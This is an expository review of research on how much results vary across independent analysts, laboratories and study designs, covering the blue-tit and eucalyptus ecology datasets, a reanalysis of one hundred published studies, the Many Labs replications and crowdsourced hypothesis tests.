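Here w is the fraction of the distance to the shared value that each team moves. The gap between any two teams' estimates shrinks by that fraction, so if w is 0.47, the interquartile range falls by 47%, as it did in the finance experiment. The range falls by the same amount even if the shared value is badly wrong.

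The finance teams' median estimates hardly moved between the first reports and the last. In the formula, that happens only if the shared value is close to the original median. Teams may have corrected mistakes that had been scattered on both sides of a sound answer, or they may have copied highly rated papers whose results were already typical. The early fall in extreme estimates favours correction, at least for the worst errors. Copying is a more natural explanation for the final reports, in which the organisers explicitly allowed it. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) found that convergence came largely from imitation when AI agents went through a similar experiment.

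Publication could have a similar effect. Menkveld and colleagues expect published estimates to differ less than those in their experiment, partly because published papers go through more review. They also mention p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. If researchers all search for the same kind of result, their estimates will agree more and be less accurate.

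In the economics project, teams that followed the prescribed design exactly tended to get results close to those from the cleaned data, so the third round probably brought teams closer to applying the organisers' instructions correctly. It could not show whether those instructions led to the true effect of the policy. If full-time work was already growing faster among people in their late twenties than among those in their early thirties, the prescribed comparison would include that difference in the estimated effect of DACA unless a team adjusted for it. Huntington-Klein and colleagues warn that untested standards "could reduce variability around wrong answers". The artificial data that Yücel and colleagues suggest for brain imaging would expose such errors here too. Organisers could also detect imitation by showing some teams a polished paper with a deliberate mistake.

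## Whether such disagreement is typical: ecology datasets and one hundred published studies

The organisers of the studies described so far chose their own questions, and some may have picked ones on which they expected analysts to disagree. If so, those studies are a poor guide to ordinary research. Holzmeister and colleagues looked for many-analyst studies in the social sciences with comparable effect sizes and standard errors, and found only three, covering five hypotheses in total. Two later projects come closer to ordinary research. One used two datasets from ecology, and the other started from a random sample of published articles.

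### Blue tits and eucalyptus seedlings

Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recruited 174 teams of ecologists and evolutionary biologists for *Same data, different analysts* and let them choose between two unpublished datasets. The first came from an experiment in an English wood with blue tits, a species of small bird. Researchers had moved newly hatched chicks between nests to make some broods about a quarter larger and others about a quarter smaller, and had left a third group alone. They weighed and measured 3,720 chicks at 14 days old. Teams that chose this dataset had to say how strongly competition with siblings influences a chick's growth.

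The second dataset came from a survey of 351 plots on Australian farmland, where landowners had removed their livestock hoping that eucalyptus trees would grow back. The question was how grass cover influences the arrival of new seedlings. Gould and colleagues deliberately made both questions about as specific as the ones ecologists usually ask.

To compare the results, they converted each one to a correlation r and applied Fisher's transformation:

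Zr = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For weak correlations, Zr is almost the same as r, but as r approaches −1 or 1, Zr moves much further from zero than r does. The lowest eucalyptus estimate, a Zr of −4.47, corresponds to a correlation of −0.9997, which is not believable for seedlings in a field.

| | Blue tits | Eucalyptus |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 131 | 79 |
| Average Zr (95% interval) | −0.35 (−0.41 to −0.29) | −0.09 (−0.22 to 0.03) |
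| Lowest and highest | −1.55 and 0.38 | −4.47 and 0.39 |
| Significantly negative | 93 | 15 |
| Not significant | 36 | 53 |
| Significantly positive | 2 | 11 |
| τ², all estimates | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| τ² without the two highest and two lowest | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| τ² without analyses that any reviewer called unpublishable | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| τ² for teams with a self-rated expert | 0.09 | 0.58 |

Most of the blue-tit teams agreed that chicks with more siblings grow less, but they disagreed on how much less. Their estimates were spread almost continuously from −0.93 to 0.19. Of their 74 written conclusions, 64 reported a negative effect, 27 of them with reservations, and none reported a positive one. The eucalyptus teams' written conclusions were more divided. Of 63 conclusions, 31 reported that grass cover makes no difference or that there was no evidence of one, 18 reported a negative effect, 6 a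 positive effect and 8 a mixture.

Some teams submitted several estimates, so the τ² in the table includes differences within teams as well as between them. In the blue tit model, differences between teams account for 0.03 of the 0.08. Without the four extreme estimates, that figure becomes 0.04, which makes the standard deviation between teams about 0.2, more than half the average effect. Gould and colleagues compare their total τ² values with those from 31 recent meta-analyses, which had a median of 0.105. Many analysts working from one dataset can therefore produce nearly as much variation as a typical collection of separate studies.

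### Outliers and reviewers

One estimate, −4.47, accounts for nearly all of the eucalyptus total of 0.27. It lies 4.38 from the average, and 4.38² divided by 78 is about 0.25. The extreme negative estimates, with sample sizes of 117, 90 and 18, came from analysts who used a small part of the data or averaged plots together until few data points remained. Without the outliers, the analysts' choices moved the eucalyptus estimates roughly as much as sampling error would have.

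The blue-tit outliers have a different explanation. The highest and lowest estimates came from the same analyst, who ran one model on the chicks' weight and an otherwise identical one on the length of a leg bone. Both models included the number of chicks just after the swap and the number on day 14, which had a correlation of 0.89. When two predictors are so similar, a regression can barely separate their effects, and small quirks in the data can strongly affect the coefficients. In one model the first count had a strong positive coefficient and the second a negative one, and in the other model the signs were reversed. But this problem does not explain the general spread. When Gould and colleagues removed every analysis that contained both counts, τ² fell only from 0.08 to 0.07.

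Removing badly rated analyses reduced disagreement in the eucalyptus data, apparently because it removed the worst outlier, but it did not reduce disagreement in the blue-tit data. When Gould and colleagues also dropped every analysis that any reviewer thought needed major revisions, the blue-tit τ² rose to 0.14, though only 32 estimates remained. At least one of the extreme eucalyptus estimates very likely came from a team with a self-rated expert, since τ² among such teams was as high as 0.58.

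Across all the analyses in the ecology study, reviewers' ratings did not predict how far an estimate lay from the average, whereas in the red-card study highly rated analyses had agreed more closely. But the ecology reviewers' ratings were too inconsistent to have predicted much. Agreement between reviewers was 0.01 for the scores out of 100 and −0.14 for the verdicts on whether an analysis was publishable, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Gould and colleagues also noticed seemingly flawed analyses that reviewers had let through. So the quality of an analysis may well affect how far its estimate lies from the average, even though these reviewers could not measure that quality.

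Two features of the models were no better at explaining how far a team's estimate was from the average. The first, how unusual the team's set of variables was, explained less than 1% of the variation in that distance in either dataset. The second, tested only for eucalyptus, was whether the model included random effects, which are terms that allow for plots at the same site resembling one another. Both measures are crude. For example, a model can have an unusual set of variables and still lack the one that would have changed the estimate.

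### Why the two datasets differed

Without outliers, the spread in results (τ) was about 0.26 for the blue tit dataset and 0.1 for the eucalyptus dataset. The teams came from one pool of volunteers, so the difference is probably due to the data and the questions.

Gould and colleagues suggest that analysts disagree less when a relationship is weak. If grass hardly affects seedlings, most sensible analyses will find an effect near zero. Gould and colleagues also point out that blue-tit analysts used very different subsets of the data. About three-quarters of the eucalyptus models used nearly all the plots, whereas half the blue-tit models left out at least 29% of the chicks. Smaller subsets have more sampling error, which would make estimates vary more.

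The extra sampling error is too small to explain much, though. If an analyst drops a random 29% of 3,720 chicks, Zr will typically differ from its full-sample value by about 0.01. Chicks in one nest are alike, so it may be fairer to count the 452 broods instead, but even then the typical difference is 0.03. To produce a τ of 0.26, the subsets would have to differ systematically, for example because some analysts kept only the broods the researchers had altered.

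The blue-tit question also had more possible meanings than the eucalyptus one. Growth could be weight or leg length, and competition could be the experimental treatment or one of several counts of chicks, so analysts could choose different estimands. The count on day 14 is an especially awkward measure of competition, since a nest may have few chicks left because the others starved. Nearly all the eucalyptus analysts counted seedlings, though some counted only certain sizes.

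The eucalyptus teams disagreed more than the blue-tit teams, however, when Gould and colleagues asked them to use their models to predict outcomes under specified conditions. Even after the organisers had discarded the most implausible predictions, those for a plot with middling conditions ranged from 0.04 to 44 seedlings, with an average of about 3. I² was 90% for these predictions and 50% for the equivalent blue-tit predictions. The comparison is loose because the scales differ, but teams can evidently agree that grass matters little and still disagree about how many seedlings to expect.

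### One hundred published studies

Two datasets are too few to show how often published findings depend on the analyst. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, therefore began with a stratified random sample of 600 articles published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. They chose 100 of these studies that had obtainable data and a claim corresponding to a single statistical result. They excluded any study whose result a separate team had tried and failed to reproduce with the original method. At least five analysts, each working alone, reanalysed each claim. In total, 457 people completed 504 reanalyses.

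Every analyst did two tasks. In the first, they tested the claim in whatever way they thought best and drew one conclusion. In the second, they produced one estimate to compare with the published one. For this second task, the organisers sometimes fixed a choice, such as which participants to exclude, so that both estimates referred to the same result. Analysts therefore had less freedom in estimating effect sizes than in reaching their conclusions.

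| | Individual reanalyses | Studies in which every reanalysis did so |
|---|---|---|
| Effect within 0.05 of the original (Cohen's d) | 34% | 5% |
| Effect within 0.20 of the original | 57% | 23% |
| Same conclusion as the original | 74% | 34% |

Another 24% of the conclusions were that there was no effect or that the result was inconclusive, and the remaining 2% were that the effect was in the opposite direction.

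A tolerance of 0.05 is strict, because the standard error of d is about 0.14 in an experiment with two groups of 100 people. Two analysts' estimates could differ by more than 0.05 and still differ by much less than the standard error. The wider tolerance of 0.20 is about 1.4 standard errors in such a study and nearly half the median published effect of 0.43, yet 43% of the reanalyses fell outside it.

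The same tolerance of 0.05 in d can be applied to the red-card study, where it corresponds to multiplying or dividing an odds ratio by 1.095. More than half of the red-card estimates were that close to their median of 1.31. Most estimates in the immigration study also lay in a narrow band around zero. A fixed tolerance is easier to meet when effects are small, as they were in both studies, and estimates are more likely to be close to their own median than to a previously published result. Still, this evidence suggests that the best-known cases became known for disagreement because of a few outliers and divided conclusions, and that most of their estimates were not unusually far apart.

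The share of studies with unanimous support, 34%, depends on how many analysts reanalyzed each study. If 90% of analysts would support a claim, five chosen at random would all support it 59% of the time, and twenty would all support it 12% of the time. Aczel and colleagues report that in 80 of the 100 studies, more than half of the reanalyses supported the original claim.

The rate at which pairs of analysts disagree is more useful for predicting what a second analyst would say. If every claim had the same 74% chance of support from each analyst, all five would support it in 22% of studies. The actual figure is 34%, which means some claims are more likely to be supported than others. Together, the 74% and 34% figures imply that two analysts of one claim would disagree about whether the data support it roughly 30% of the time. Two teams contradicted each other about as often in the brain-imaging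 study, so that study was not a worst case on this measure either.

### Smaller effects on reanalysis

The reanalysts tended to find smaller effects than the original authors, with the mean falling from 0.73 to 0.49 and the median from 0.43 to 0.35. Aczel and colleagues say that the original authors may have favoured large effects, the reanalysts small ones, or both. How the claims were chosen probably contributed, because each claim rested on a statistically significant result. If p-hacking produced some of those results, new analysts will on average find smaller effects.

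*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026), published in the same issue of *Nature*, did not find this shrinkage. After robustness checks, 72% of significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction, and the median effect was 99% of the published one. Robustness checks usually alter a few choices in the original analysis, whereas the reanalysts in the other project could start afresh. A reader who relies on such checks may therefore overestimate how closely an independent analyst's result would match the published one.

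### Experiments and observational data

All the reanalysts supported the original conclusion in nearly half of the experimental studies but in less than a third of the observational ones. Individual reanalyses matched the original conclusion 13 percentage points more often for experiments, and the highest and lowest estimates tended to be closer together. Aczel and colleagues suggest this is because experimenters control how the data arise and record fewer variables, which leaves analysts with fewer decisions. They did not test these differences for significance, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

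This gives the original suspicion some support. The red-card, immigration, finance, DACA and marriage studies all used observational data, so many-analyst research has leaned towards the kind of data on which analysts disagree more. But using experimental data doesn't guarantee agreement. The blue-tit data came from an experiment, and outliers aside, those estimates varied more than the estimates from the eucalyptus survey. An experiment narrows analysts' choices only if they stick to the comparison it was designed for, and the blue-tit analysts were free to use natural differences in brood size as well.

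Other factors explained little of the disagreement. Results varied by about the same amount in economics, political science and psychology. Analysts who rated their statistical skills highly were no closer to the original estimates than other analysts, but most rated themselves highly, leaving few novices for comparison. In the economics and political science study, more experienced teams found lower robustness. Peer evaluators did not find the reanalyses generally inadequate, and analyses they rated as medium quality supported the original conclusions more often than those they rated as high quality. Larger samples did not reduce the disagreement either, as expected, since they reduce only sampling error.

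### What could bias these figures

The analysts had access to the published article. Aczel and colleagues considered hiding the original methods but decided that this would often mean removing the theory too, since many articles mix the two. Seeing the original approach probably led some analysts to use a similar one, which would make the results look more robust than they are. Others may have wanted to find something new. About 41 of the 504 reanalyses were by people who already knew the study, and 17% of these reached a different conclusion, compared with 26% overall, a difference of only three or four reanalyses.

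The selection of studies may also make the literature look more reliable than it is. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24% of the 600 sampled articles. Researchers who keep and share their data may be more careful than those who don't, and the project then removed studies with results that could not be reproduced.

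The volunteers selected themselves too. More than 1,100 people signed up, but fewer than half submitted an analysis, and they chose which studies to work on. They may have avoided or abandoned datasets that were hard to understand. But some of the disagreement may come from mistakes by the reanalysts or the original authors, since the peer evaluators read descriptions of the analyses and their results without checking the code for errors.

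Reanalysing old data is also an easier test to pass than collecting a new sample. Researchers in the same programme repeated 164 studies with new data, and the Center for Open Science reports that 49% succeeded by the usual criterion, a significant result with the same pattern. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. These repetitions followed the original methods as closely as possible, so analytic freedom can explain little of that drop.

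## One protocol at many sites: the Many Labs replications

When an attempt to repeat a study fails, the original researchers often reply that the effect is real but depends on who takes part, or where. Psychologists call such an unrecognised influence a hidden moderator. Multi-site replications can test for one, because if an effect depends heavily on local circumstances, results should differ between sites by more than sampling error. For most of the psychological effects tested this way so far, researchers could not detect such differences.

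Sampling error alone can make two sites seem to contradict each other. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of Josh, who finds that threat lowers academic performance, and Nina, who runs the same study at her own university and finds no effect. This could happen without any difference between their students. Suppose that each researcher tests 100 people, half of them under threat, and that the true effect at both universities is a Cohen's d of 0.3. The standard error is about 0.2, so each has roughly a one-in-three chance of a significant result. In about 44% of such pairs, one researcher will find a significant effect and the other won't.

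### How a multi-site replication works

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports Many Labs 1, which set the pattern for the later Many Labs projects. The organisers put out a call for collaborators and obtained 36 samples with 6,344 participants in total. Every participant completed 12 short studies, which tested 13 effects, in one session in a web browser. Each site had to follow the protocol, recruit at least 80 people, post a video simulating its procedure and record any changes. Sites decided when to stop recruiting but could not see their data until they had finished, so they could not stop as soon as the results looked good. The organisers analysed all the data in the same way, which removed the analytic freedom that teams in many-analyst studies have.

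Running the same protocol at every site sometimes requires changing the wording. One study tested anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, by asking for the height of Mount Everest. The organisers converted the numbers to metres for countries that use the metric system. Another study tested whether glimpsing the American flag makes people more conservative. Editing each country's flag into the photographs would have been impractical, so the organisers kept the American one and counted only the US sites as direct replications.

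Ten of the 13 effects replicated consistently, and one received weak support. The flag effect and a similar effect for pictures of money did not replicate. Results differed little between US and non-US sites, or between online and in-person testing.

Thirteen effects are not many, and they may have been unusually stable, so Many Labs 2 tested 28, including some that researchers expected to vary between samples or settings. It had 15,305 participants in 125 samples, and each sample received about half of the studies. Fifteen effects were significant in the original direction, and the median d was 0.15, compared with 0.60 in the original studies. Many Labs 3 (2016) used 20 university participant pools and one online sample to test whether results depend on when in the semester students take part, and found little evidence that they do.

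### How much the sites differed

Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020), in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, reanalysed these three projects together with ten registered replication reports, in each of which many laboratories repeated one well-known study following a plan fixed in advance. The table gives their figures for the Many Labs projects, except for the number of samples and countries in Many Labs 2, which come from that project's own report. They counted the four anchoring questions in Many Labs 1 separately, so its total is 16 effects rather than 13. An effect counts as varying if the 95% interval for I², the share of variance that lies between sites, excludes zero.

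| | Many Labs 1 | Many Labs 2 | Many Labs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 36 | 125 | 21 |
| Countries or territories | 10 | 36 | 2 |
| Effects | 16 | 28 | 10 |
| Average participants per effect | 5,975 | 6,570 | 2,845 |
| Effects that varied between sites | 7 | 13 | 0 |

The registered replication reports covered another 14 effects, none of which varied detectably. In all, 48 of the 68 effects (71%) did not vary significantly between sites. Klein and colleagues count 11 varying effects in Many Labs 2 instead of 13 because they used a stricter threshold (p < 0.001, according to lecture slides by Klein, 2018).

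For effects expressed as correlations, the median standard deviation of the true effects across sites (τ) was 0.047. The ecology study used nearly the same scale, and even without outliers its τ was about 0.26 for the blue-tit data and 0.1 for the eucalyptus data. The topics are too different for an exact comparison, but analysts choosing their own methods for one dataset differed more than laboratories usually do when they follow one protocol with different people.

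Some effects did vary a lot. For the Everest question, the average d was 2.41 and τ was 0.69. Even a site two standard deviations below the average would have a d of about 1.0, which is still large, so the sites differed mainly in how large the anchoring effect was. Variation mattered more for an effect in Many Labs 2, the tendency to picture wealthier residents living further north in a city. The average correlation was 0.20 and τ was 0.25. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one site in five has an effect in the opposite direction.

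### Larger effects vary more

Results varied more between sites when the effect was larger. Across 43 effects measured as differences between group averages, Olsson-Collentine and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between effect size and τ. The correlation was still 0.74 without the anchoring questions, which had some of the largest effects. Of the 43 effects, 22 were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and their average τ was only 0.018.

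Measurement error may be part of the reason. An imprecise questionnaire or test makes a correlation look weaker than it is, and precision can differ between sites. Suppose imprecision multiplies the true correlation by 0.6 at one site and by 0.8 at another. A true correlation of 0.5 then appears as 0.3 at the first site and 0.4 at the second, but a true correlation of zero appears as zero at both. The projects did not report how precise their measurements were, so Olsson-Collentine and colleagues could not check whether this explains the pattern.

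Local knowledge may matter too. One anchoring question was about the population of Chicago, and people who live near Chicago are more likely to know the answer and ignore the anchor. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

However, a large effect does not have to vary from site to site. In the Stroop task, people are slower to name the ink colour of a word when the word spells a different colour. Many Labs 3 found an average correlation of 0.41 for the Stroop effect, with an estimated τ of zero and an upper limit of 0.027.

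The projects could not rule out small differences between sites. If the true I² was 25%, they had on average a 43% chance of detecting the variation, compared with 90% for an I² of 50%. For sites with 100 participants each, an I² of 25% corresponds to a τ of about 0.12 in Cohen's d. That is small compared with the Everest effect, but not compared with the median effect of 0.15 in Many Labs 2. For an effect of that median size, a τ of 0.12 would mean that roughly one site in ten had a true effect in the opposite direction.

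Some small differences between sites also seem to have gone undetected. If no effect had varied between sites, about 32 of the 68 estimates of τ would have been above zero by chance. The actual number was 52, more than twice the number of effects with significant variation. So an effect without significant variation may still have varied between sites, although for most effects any variation was probably small.

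### Ego depletion at 23 laboratories

Ego depletion is the idea that exerting self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next. For a registered replication report published in 2016, 23 laboratories in ten countries randomly assigned students to a mentally demanding task or a neutral one, then measured their performance on a second task. In the reanalysis by Olsson-Collentine and colleagues, the average d was 0.00 and the estimated τ was also zero.

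Laboratories can get different results even when τ is zero. If each one tests about 100 people and the true effect is zero everywhere, sampling error will typically spread 23 estimates of d from about −0.4 to 0.4, and there is a 69% chance that at least one laboratory will find a significant effect in either direction. A laboratory that saw only its own d of 0.4 might reasonably have believed that it had confirmed ego depletion, and one that saw only its own −0.4 might have proposed a theory about why effort improves performance, even though chance would produce both results.

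The 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to 0.17, so the data don't exclude modest effects at some sites. But effects in the opposite direction at other sites would have to cancel them out for the average to be zero. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues consider it more likely that an effect that averages zero in direct replications doesn't exist in any of the populations or settings tested.

Their argument applies only to the protocol the laboratories used. If the demanding task did not use up anyone's self-control, all 23 laboratories would find no effect and agree closely.

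### Would experts have succeeded?

Researchers whose findings fail to replicate sometimes blame the protocol or the skill of the people who carried it out. *Kinds of Replication* cites Many Labs 2 against this explanation, because which laboratory ran a study hardly affected the result. But Many Labs 2 was not designed to compare experts with novices. In Many Labs 1, a web browser presented every task, so an experimenter's skill had little chance to affect the result.

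Many Labs 4 (2022) tested the complaint directly, using a well-known finding that people defend their culture's values more strongly after thinking about their own death. Some laboratories followed a protocol prepared with advice from the original authors, and others designed their own version from the published article. After exclusions, the project had 1,550 participants at 17 laboratories. Neither version produced the effect, so the original authors' advice was not enough to reproduce it. The experiment couldn't show whether expert advice helps in general, because there was no effect for the advice to strengthen.

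Many Labs 5 (2020) returned to ten studies from the Reproducibility Project, an earlier attempt to repeat 100 psychology experiments. The original authors had expressed concerns about the designs of these ten replications, nearly all of which had failed. The organisers revised the protocols, submitted them to expert peer review, and ran the old and new versions side by side at several laboratories. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

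If most of the ten true effects are close to zero, no protocol could have made the measured effects much larger, so Many Labs 5 also provides little evidence of how much expert review improves studies of real effects. But the complaint was that poor protocols had hidden effects of roughly the original size, and correcting the faults experts had identified in these studies did not recover those effects.

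### When the best and worst sites seem to disagree

Differences between sites are easier to misread when each site tests only a few people. In *How strong is the rhythm of perception?*, Henry, Obleser and colleagues (2025) repeated a hearing experiment that Hickok and colleagues had run on five listeners. In each trial, a listener heard noise that pulsed three times a second for three seconds and then stayed steady for one second. During the steady second, a faint tone sounded in half the trials, and the listener had to say whether it was there. Hickok and colleagues had found that accuracy kept rising and falling in time with the pulse after it stopped.

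In the replication, 25 teams in ten countries tested 149 listeners, typically five per team. The teams used the same software and instructions but their own headphones and sound cards. Henry and colleagues measured how strongly each listener's accuracy followed the rhythm. They shuffled each listener's answers 1,000 times to see how strong a rhythm would appear by chance, and expressed the real result as a z-score relative to the shuffled ones. The average z-score was 1.10, clearly above zero, so the original finding replicated.

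The teams' averages differed significantly when Henry and colleagues compared the team with the strongest average effect to the team with the weakest (p < 0.001). They write that individual teams might have reached opposite conclusions if they had run the replication alone. They also warn that a significance test means little when researchers pick the two extremes first. With 25 teams and 300 possible pairs, the most different pair will look striking even if every team is equally good.

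The test that covered all the teams gives a better idea of how much they differed. Its F statistic, the ratio of the variance of the team averages to the variance that differences between individual listeners would produce, was 1.96. Chance alone would give a ratio of about 1, so it accounts for about half the variance. The heterogeneity factor H is roughly the square root of F, or 1.4, so a team would have to widen its standard error by about 40% to allow for differences between teams.

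Chance alone could have produced much of the gap between the highest and lowest team averages. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.23, and the teams averaged about six listeners each. Even if the teams had been equivalent, the lowest average would typically be around 0.2, almost no effect, and the highest around 2.0, nearly twice the true effect of 1.10. A team with only five listeners would usually fall short of statistical significance even if its average was exactly 1.10.

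Henry and colleagues had not expected the other half of the variance, which is still unexplained. They suggest that it reflects both the listeners and peculiarities of the sites. Equipment could account for some of it, and so could recruitment, if some teams found more motivated listeners. Of the 13 characteristics they examined, only motivation was significantly related to the strength of the effect, and the correlation was weak (0.23).

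### Were the participants too alike?

Low variation between sites is less informative if the sites all recruit similar people. In Many Labs 1, 26 of the 36 samples consisted mainly of university students, and the registered replication reports relied almost entirely on students. *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory* accepts that Many Labs 2 undermines attempts to dismiss a failed replication because it took place in Topeka, Kansas, rather than Toledo, Ohio. The article is more critical of the project organisers' conclusions about culture.

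In an exploratory analysis, Many Labs 2 compared cultures that are more and less "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and found little difference in the effects. A later reanalysis, *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, found that the samples varied little in culture and that the project had little power to detect cultural differences. Other ways of measuring culture gave slightly larger differences but did not substantially change the result. Many Labs 2 therefore offers no good evidence that culture matters for these effects, but it was a weak test of the question.

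Holzmeister and colleagues found a median H of only 1.08 for differences between populations. In *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations* (2025), Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson raise a similar objection to this finding, arguing that any such estimate depends on which people researchers could have sampled. They cite *Exposing omitted moderators* (2024), in which Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson ran the same experiments on ten online samples and one laboratory sample of students. H ranged from 1.7 to 3.0 for the four effects that the study reported.

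In *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al* (2025), Holzmeister and colleagues concede that the samples in their review came mostly from WEIRD countries and may have understated population heterogeneity. But they dispute Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues' new figures. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues had chosen effects that were likely to be large, and large effects tend to vary more. They had also left out a fifth planned effect, for which H was 1.0. Their plan also called for a second analysis without inattentive participants. When Holzmeister and colleagues ran it on all 11 samples, H for the five effects fell to between 1.0 and 1.7.

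Some of that fall comes from the smaller sample. Excluding inattentive people reduced it from 6,438 to 4,037, which alone would lower an H of 3.0 to about 2.5. The two effects that started at 3.0 fell further, to 1.5 and 1.6, so inattention probably accounted for much of the variation.

Holzmeister and colleagues attribute this variation more to the recruitment platforms, which screen and pay people differently, than to the populations. Three samples from a single platform gave very similar results. But researchers who recruit online without checking attention will also get inattentive participants, so the larger values of H better indicate how far their results may differ from someone else's.

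## One hypothesis tested with many study designs

The laboratories in a multi-site replication all follow one protocol, so their agreement can't show whether a different test of the same hypothesis would give the same result. Two projects investigated this by giving teams only a hypothesis and letting each design its own study. The findings depended heavily on the design, and some designs repeatedly produced opposite results.

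### Five hypotheses and 64 designs

In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) gave 15 research teams five hypotheses, mostly about moral judgement, that each had support from one unpublished study. The teams didn't know the original methods or results, except for the researchers who had contributed those studies. The organisers worded the hypotheses as neutral questions so that nobody would know which answer to look for.

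This produced 12 or 13 designs per hypothesis, including the original ones. All were short online questionnaires. The organisers recruited about 7,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and randomly assigned each person to one design per hypothesis. They then repeated the study with about 7,500 people recruited through a survey company.

Each pair of numbers in the table gives the first run, then the repeat. Effects are in Cohen's d, except for hypothesis 5, which uses correlations. "For" means in the same direction as the original study.

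| Hypothesis | Average effect | τ | Significant results in first run | Significant results in repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People admit to automatic negative associations with stereotyped groups | 0.07, −0.07 | 0.53, 0.48 | 7 for, 5 against | 5 for, 6 against |
| 2. Negotiators who open with an extreme offer are trusted less | 1.04, 0.60 | 0.78, 0.51 | 12 for, 0 against | 10 for, 0 against |
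| 3. People who work without needing the money get moral credit | 0.33, 0.24 | 0.30, 0.22 | 10 for, 1 against | 6 for, 0 against |
| 4. A league's ban on performance-enhancing drugs matters more to people than a legal ban | 0.07, 0.03 | 0.20, 0.14 | 5 for, 1 against | 3 for, 1 against |
| 5. People who judge acts by rules, not consequences, are happier | 0.06, 0.03 | about 0.1 in both | 3 for, 0 against | 4 for, 2 against |

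Different designs gave significant results in opposite directions for hypotheses 1, 3 and 4 in the first run, and for 1, 4 and 5 in the repeat. The article reports four such hypotheses in the first run, but the counts in its *Supplements* (2019) show three in each run and four across both. Hypothesis 2 had no such conflict in either run, although its effects in the first run ranged from 0.06 to 2.41.

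A single reversed result can be due to chance, and the repeat helps to show which reversals were real. The reversals held up for hypotheses 1 and 4. All five designs that significantly contradicted hypothesis 1 did so again, and the design that contradicted hypothesis 4 gave an effect of −0.45 in the first run and −0.37 in the repeat. The design that contradicted hypothesis 3 gave −0.23 in the first run but only −0.05 in the repeat.

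Across all 64 designs, the effects in the two runs had a correlation of 0.92. This is partly because the effects for hypothesis 2 were much larger than the rest. But the effects were also correlated within each hypothesis, from about 0.6 for hypothesis 5 to 0.97 for hypothesis 2, according to figures in the *Supplements*. Sampling error would not carry over between groups of people, so most of the variation must come from the designs. Effects were generally smaller in the repeat, perhaps because the survey company's participants differed from those on Mechanical Turk, but the ranking of the designs changed little.

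When Landy and colleagues combined the two runs, the original materials reproduced all five original effects. But when they averaged the results over all the designs, only hypotheses 2 and 3 had convincing support. A multi-site replication using the original protocols might have confirmed all five hypotheses.

### Two ways to ask about prejudice

The designs for hypothesis 1 show how this can happen. One team asked people how much they agreed with a single statement, that they had unconscious negative associations with members of stigmatized groups. Most answers leaned towards disagreement, and the average was well below the scale's midpoint (d = −0.69).

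Another team asked participants to rate their first automatic reaction to six groups on a scale from negative to positive. The team compared White participants' ratings of racial minorities with their ratings of White Americans, and straight participants' ratings of gay people with their ratings of straight people. On average, participants favoured the majority groups, which supports the hypothesis (d = 0.42).

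Both results could be true of the same people. Someone who feels warmly towards every group, but slightly more warmly towards White people, would count against the hypothesis in the first design and for it in the second. Small changes in wording can also matter. The original questionnaire asked whether people "sometimes" had prejudiced feelings, and Landy and colleagues suspect that such qualifiers made it easier to agree. A third team treated people with opposing political views as the stigmatized group and found the largest effect of all.

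### Forty-five tests of competition and morality

Landy and colleagues covered five hypotheses with about a dozen designs each. *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) addressed only one question, whether competition affects moral behavior. Adam Smith thought that markets had a civilizing effect, while Karl Marx expected them to bring out the worst in people, and recent experiments have not settled the matter.

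Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The organisers picked 50 at random, and 45 of these went ahead. Every design had a competitive condition and a control condition, with real payments for participants and no deception. The organisers recruited 18,123 people, about 400 per design, through Prolific, an online platform for research participants.

Two of the designs show how much the teams' approaches differed:

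- **Puzzles:** Participants have five minutes to solve as many matrix puzzles as they can, and then report their own score. Everyone earns £0.10 for each correct answer they report. In the competitive condition, they earn another £0.70 if they report a higher score than a randomly chosen rival. The measure of moral behaviour is how much people exaggerate.
- **Sliders:** Participants move sliders to their midpoints. In the competitive condition, whoever completes the most in a group of 25 wins £10, while the control condition has no prize. Everyone then decides how much of £0.50 to give to charity, and the donation is the measure of moral behaviour.

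Both designs compare moral behaviour with and without competition, so both are fair tests of the question as worded. In the puzzle design, lying helps a participant win and competition raises the reward for lying, so the design tests whether people cheat in order to win. In the slider design, donations have no effect on who wins, so it tests whether competing makes people less generous afterwards. Competition could easily make people cheat to win without making them less generous afterwards, or the reverse.

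### Separating design from people and analysis

Huber and colleagues drew all participants from one pool and randomly assigned each to one of the 90 conditions. If each team had recruited its own participants, results could have differed because of the people as well as the designs. With random assignment, the groups differed only by chance, which each design's standard error already takes into account. Because each design used different participants, the sampling errors were also independent, unlike those in a many-analyst study.

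Huber and colleagues calculated every result twice, once with the research team's planned analysis and once with a standardized one, to separate the effects of study design from those of analysis.

| | Teams' own analyses | Standardized analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect in Cohen's d (95% interval) | −0.085 (−0.147 to −0.022) | −0.086 (−0.144 to −0.027) |
| Q, with 44 degrees of freedom | 181.1 | 161.5 |
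| τ | 0.185 | 0.169 |
| I² | 76% | 73% |
| H | 2.03 | 1.92 |

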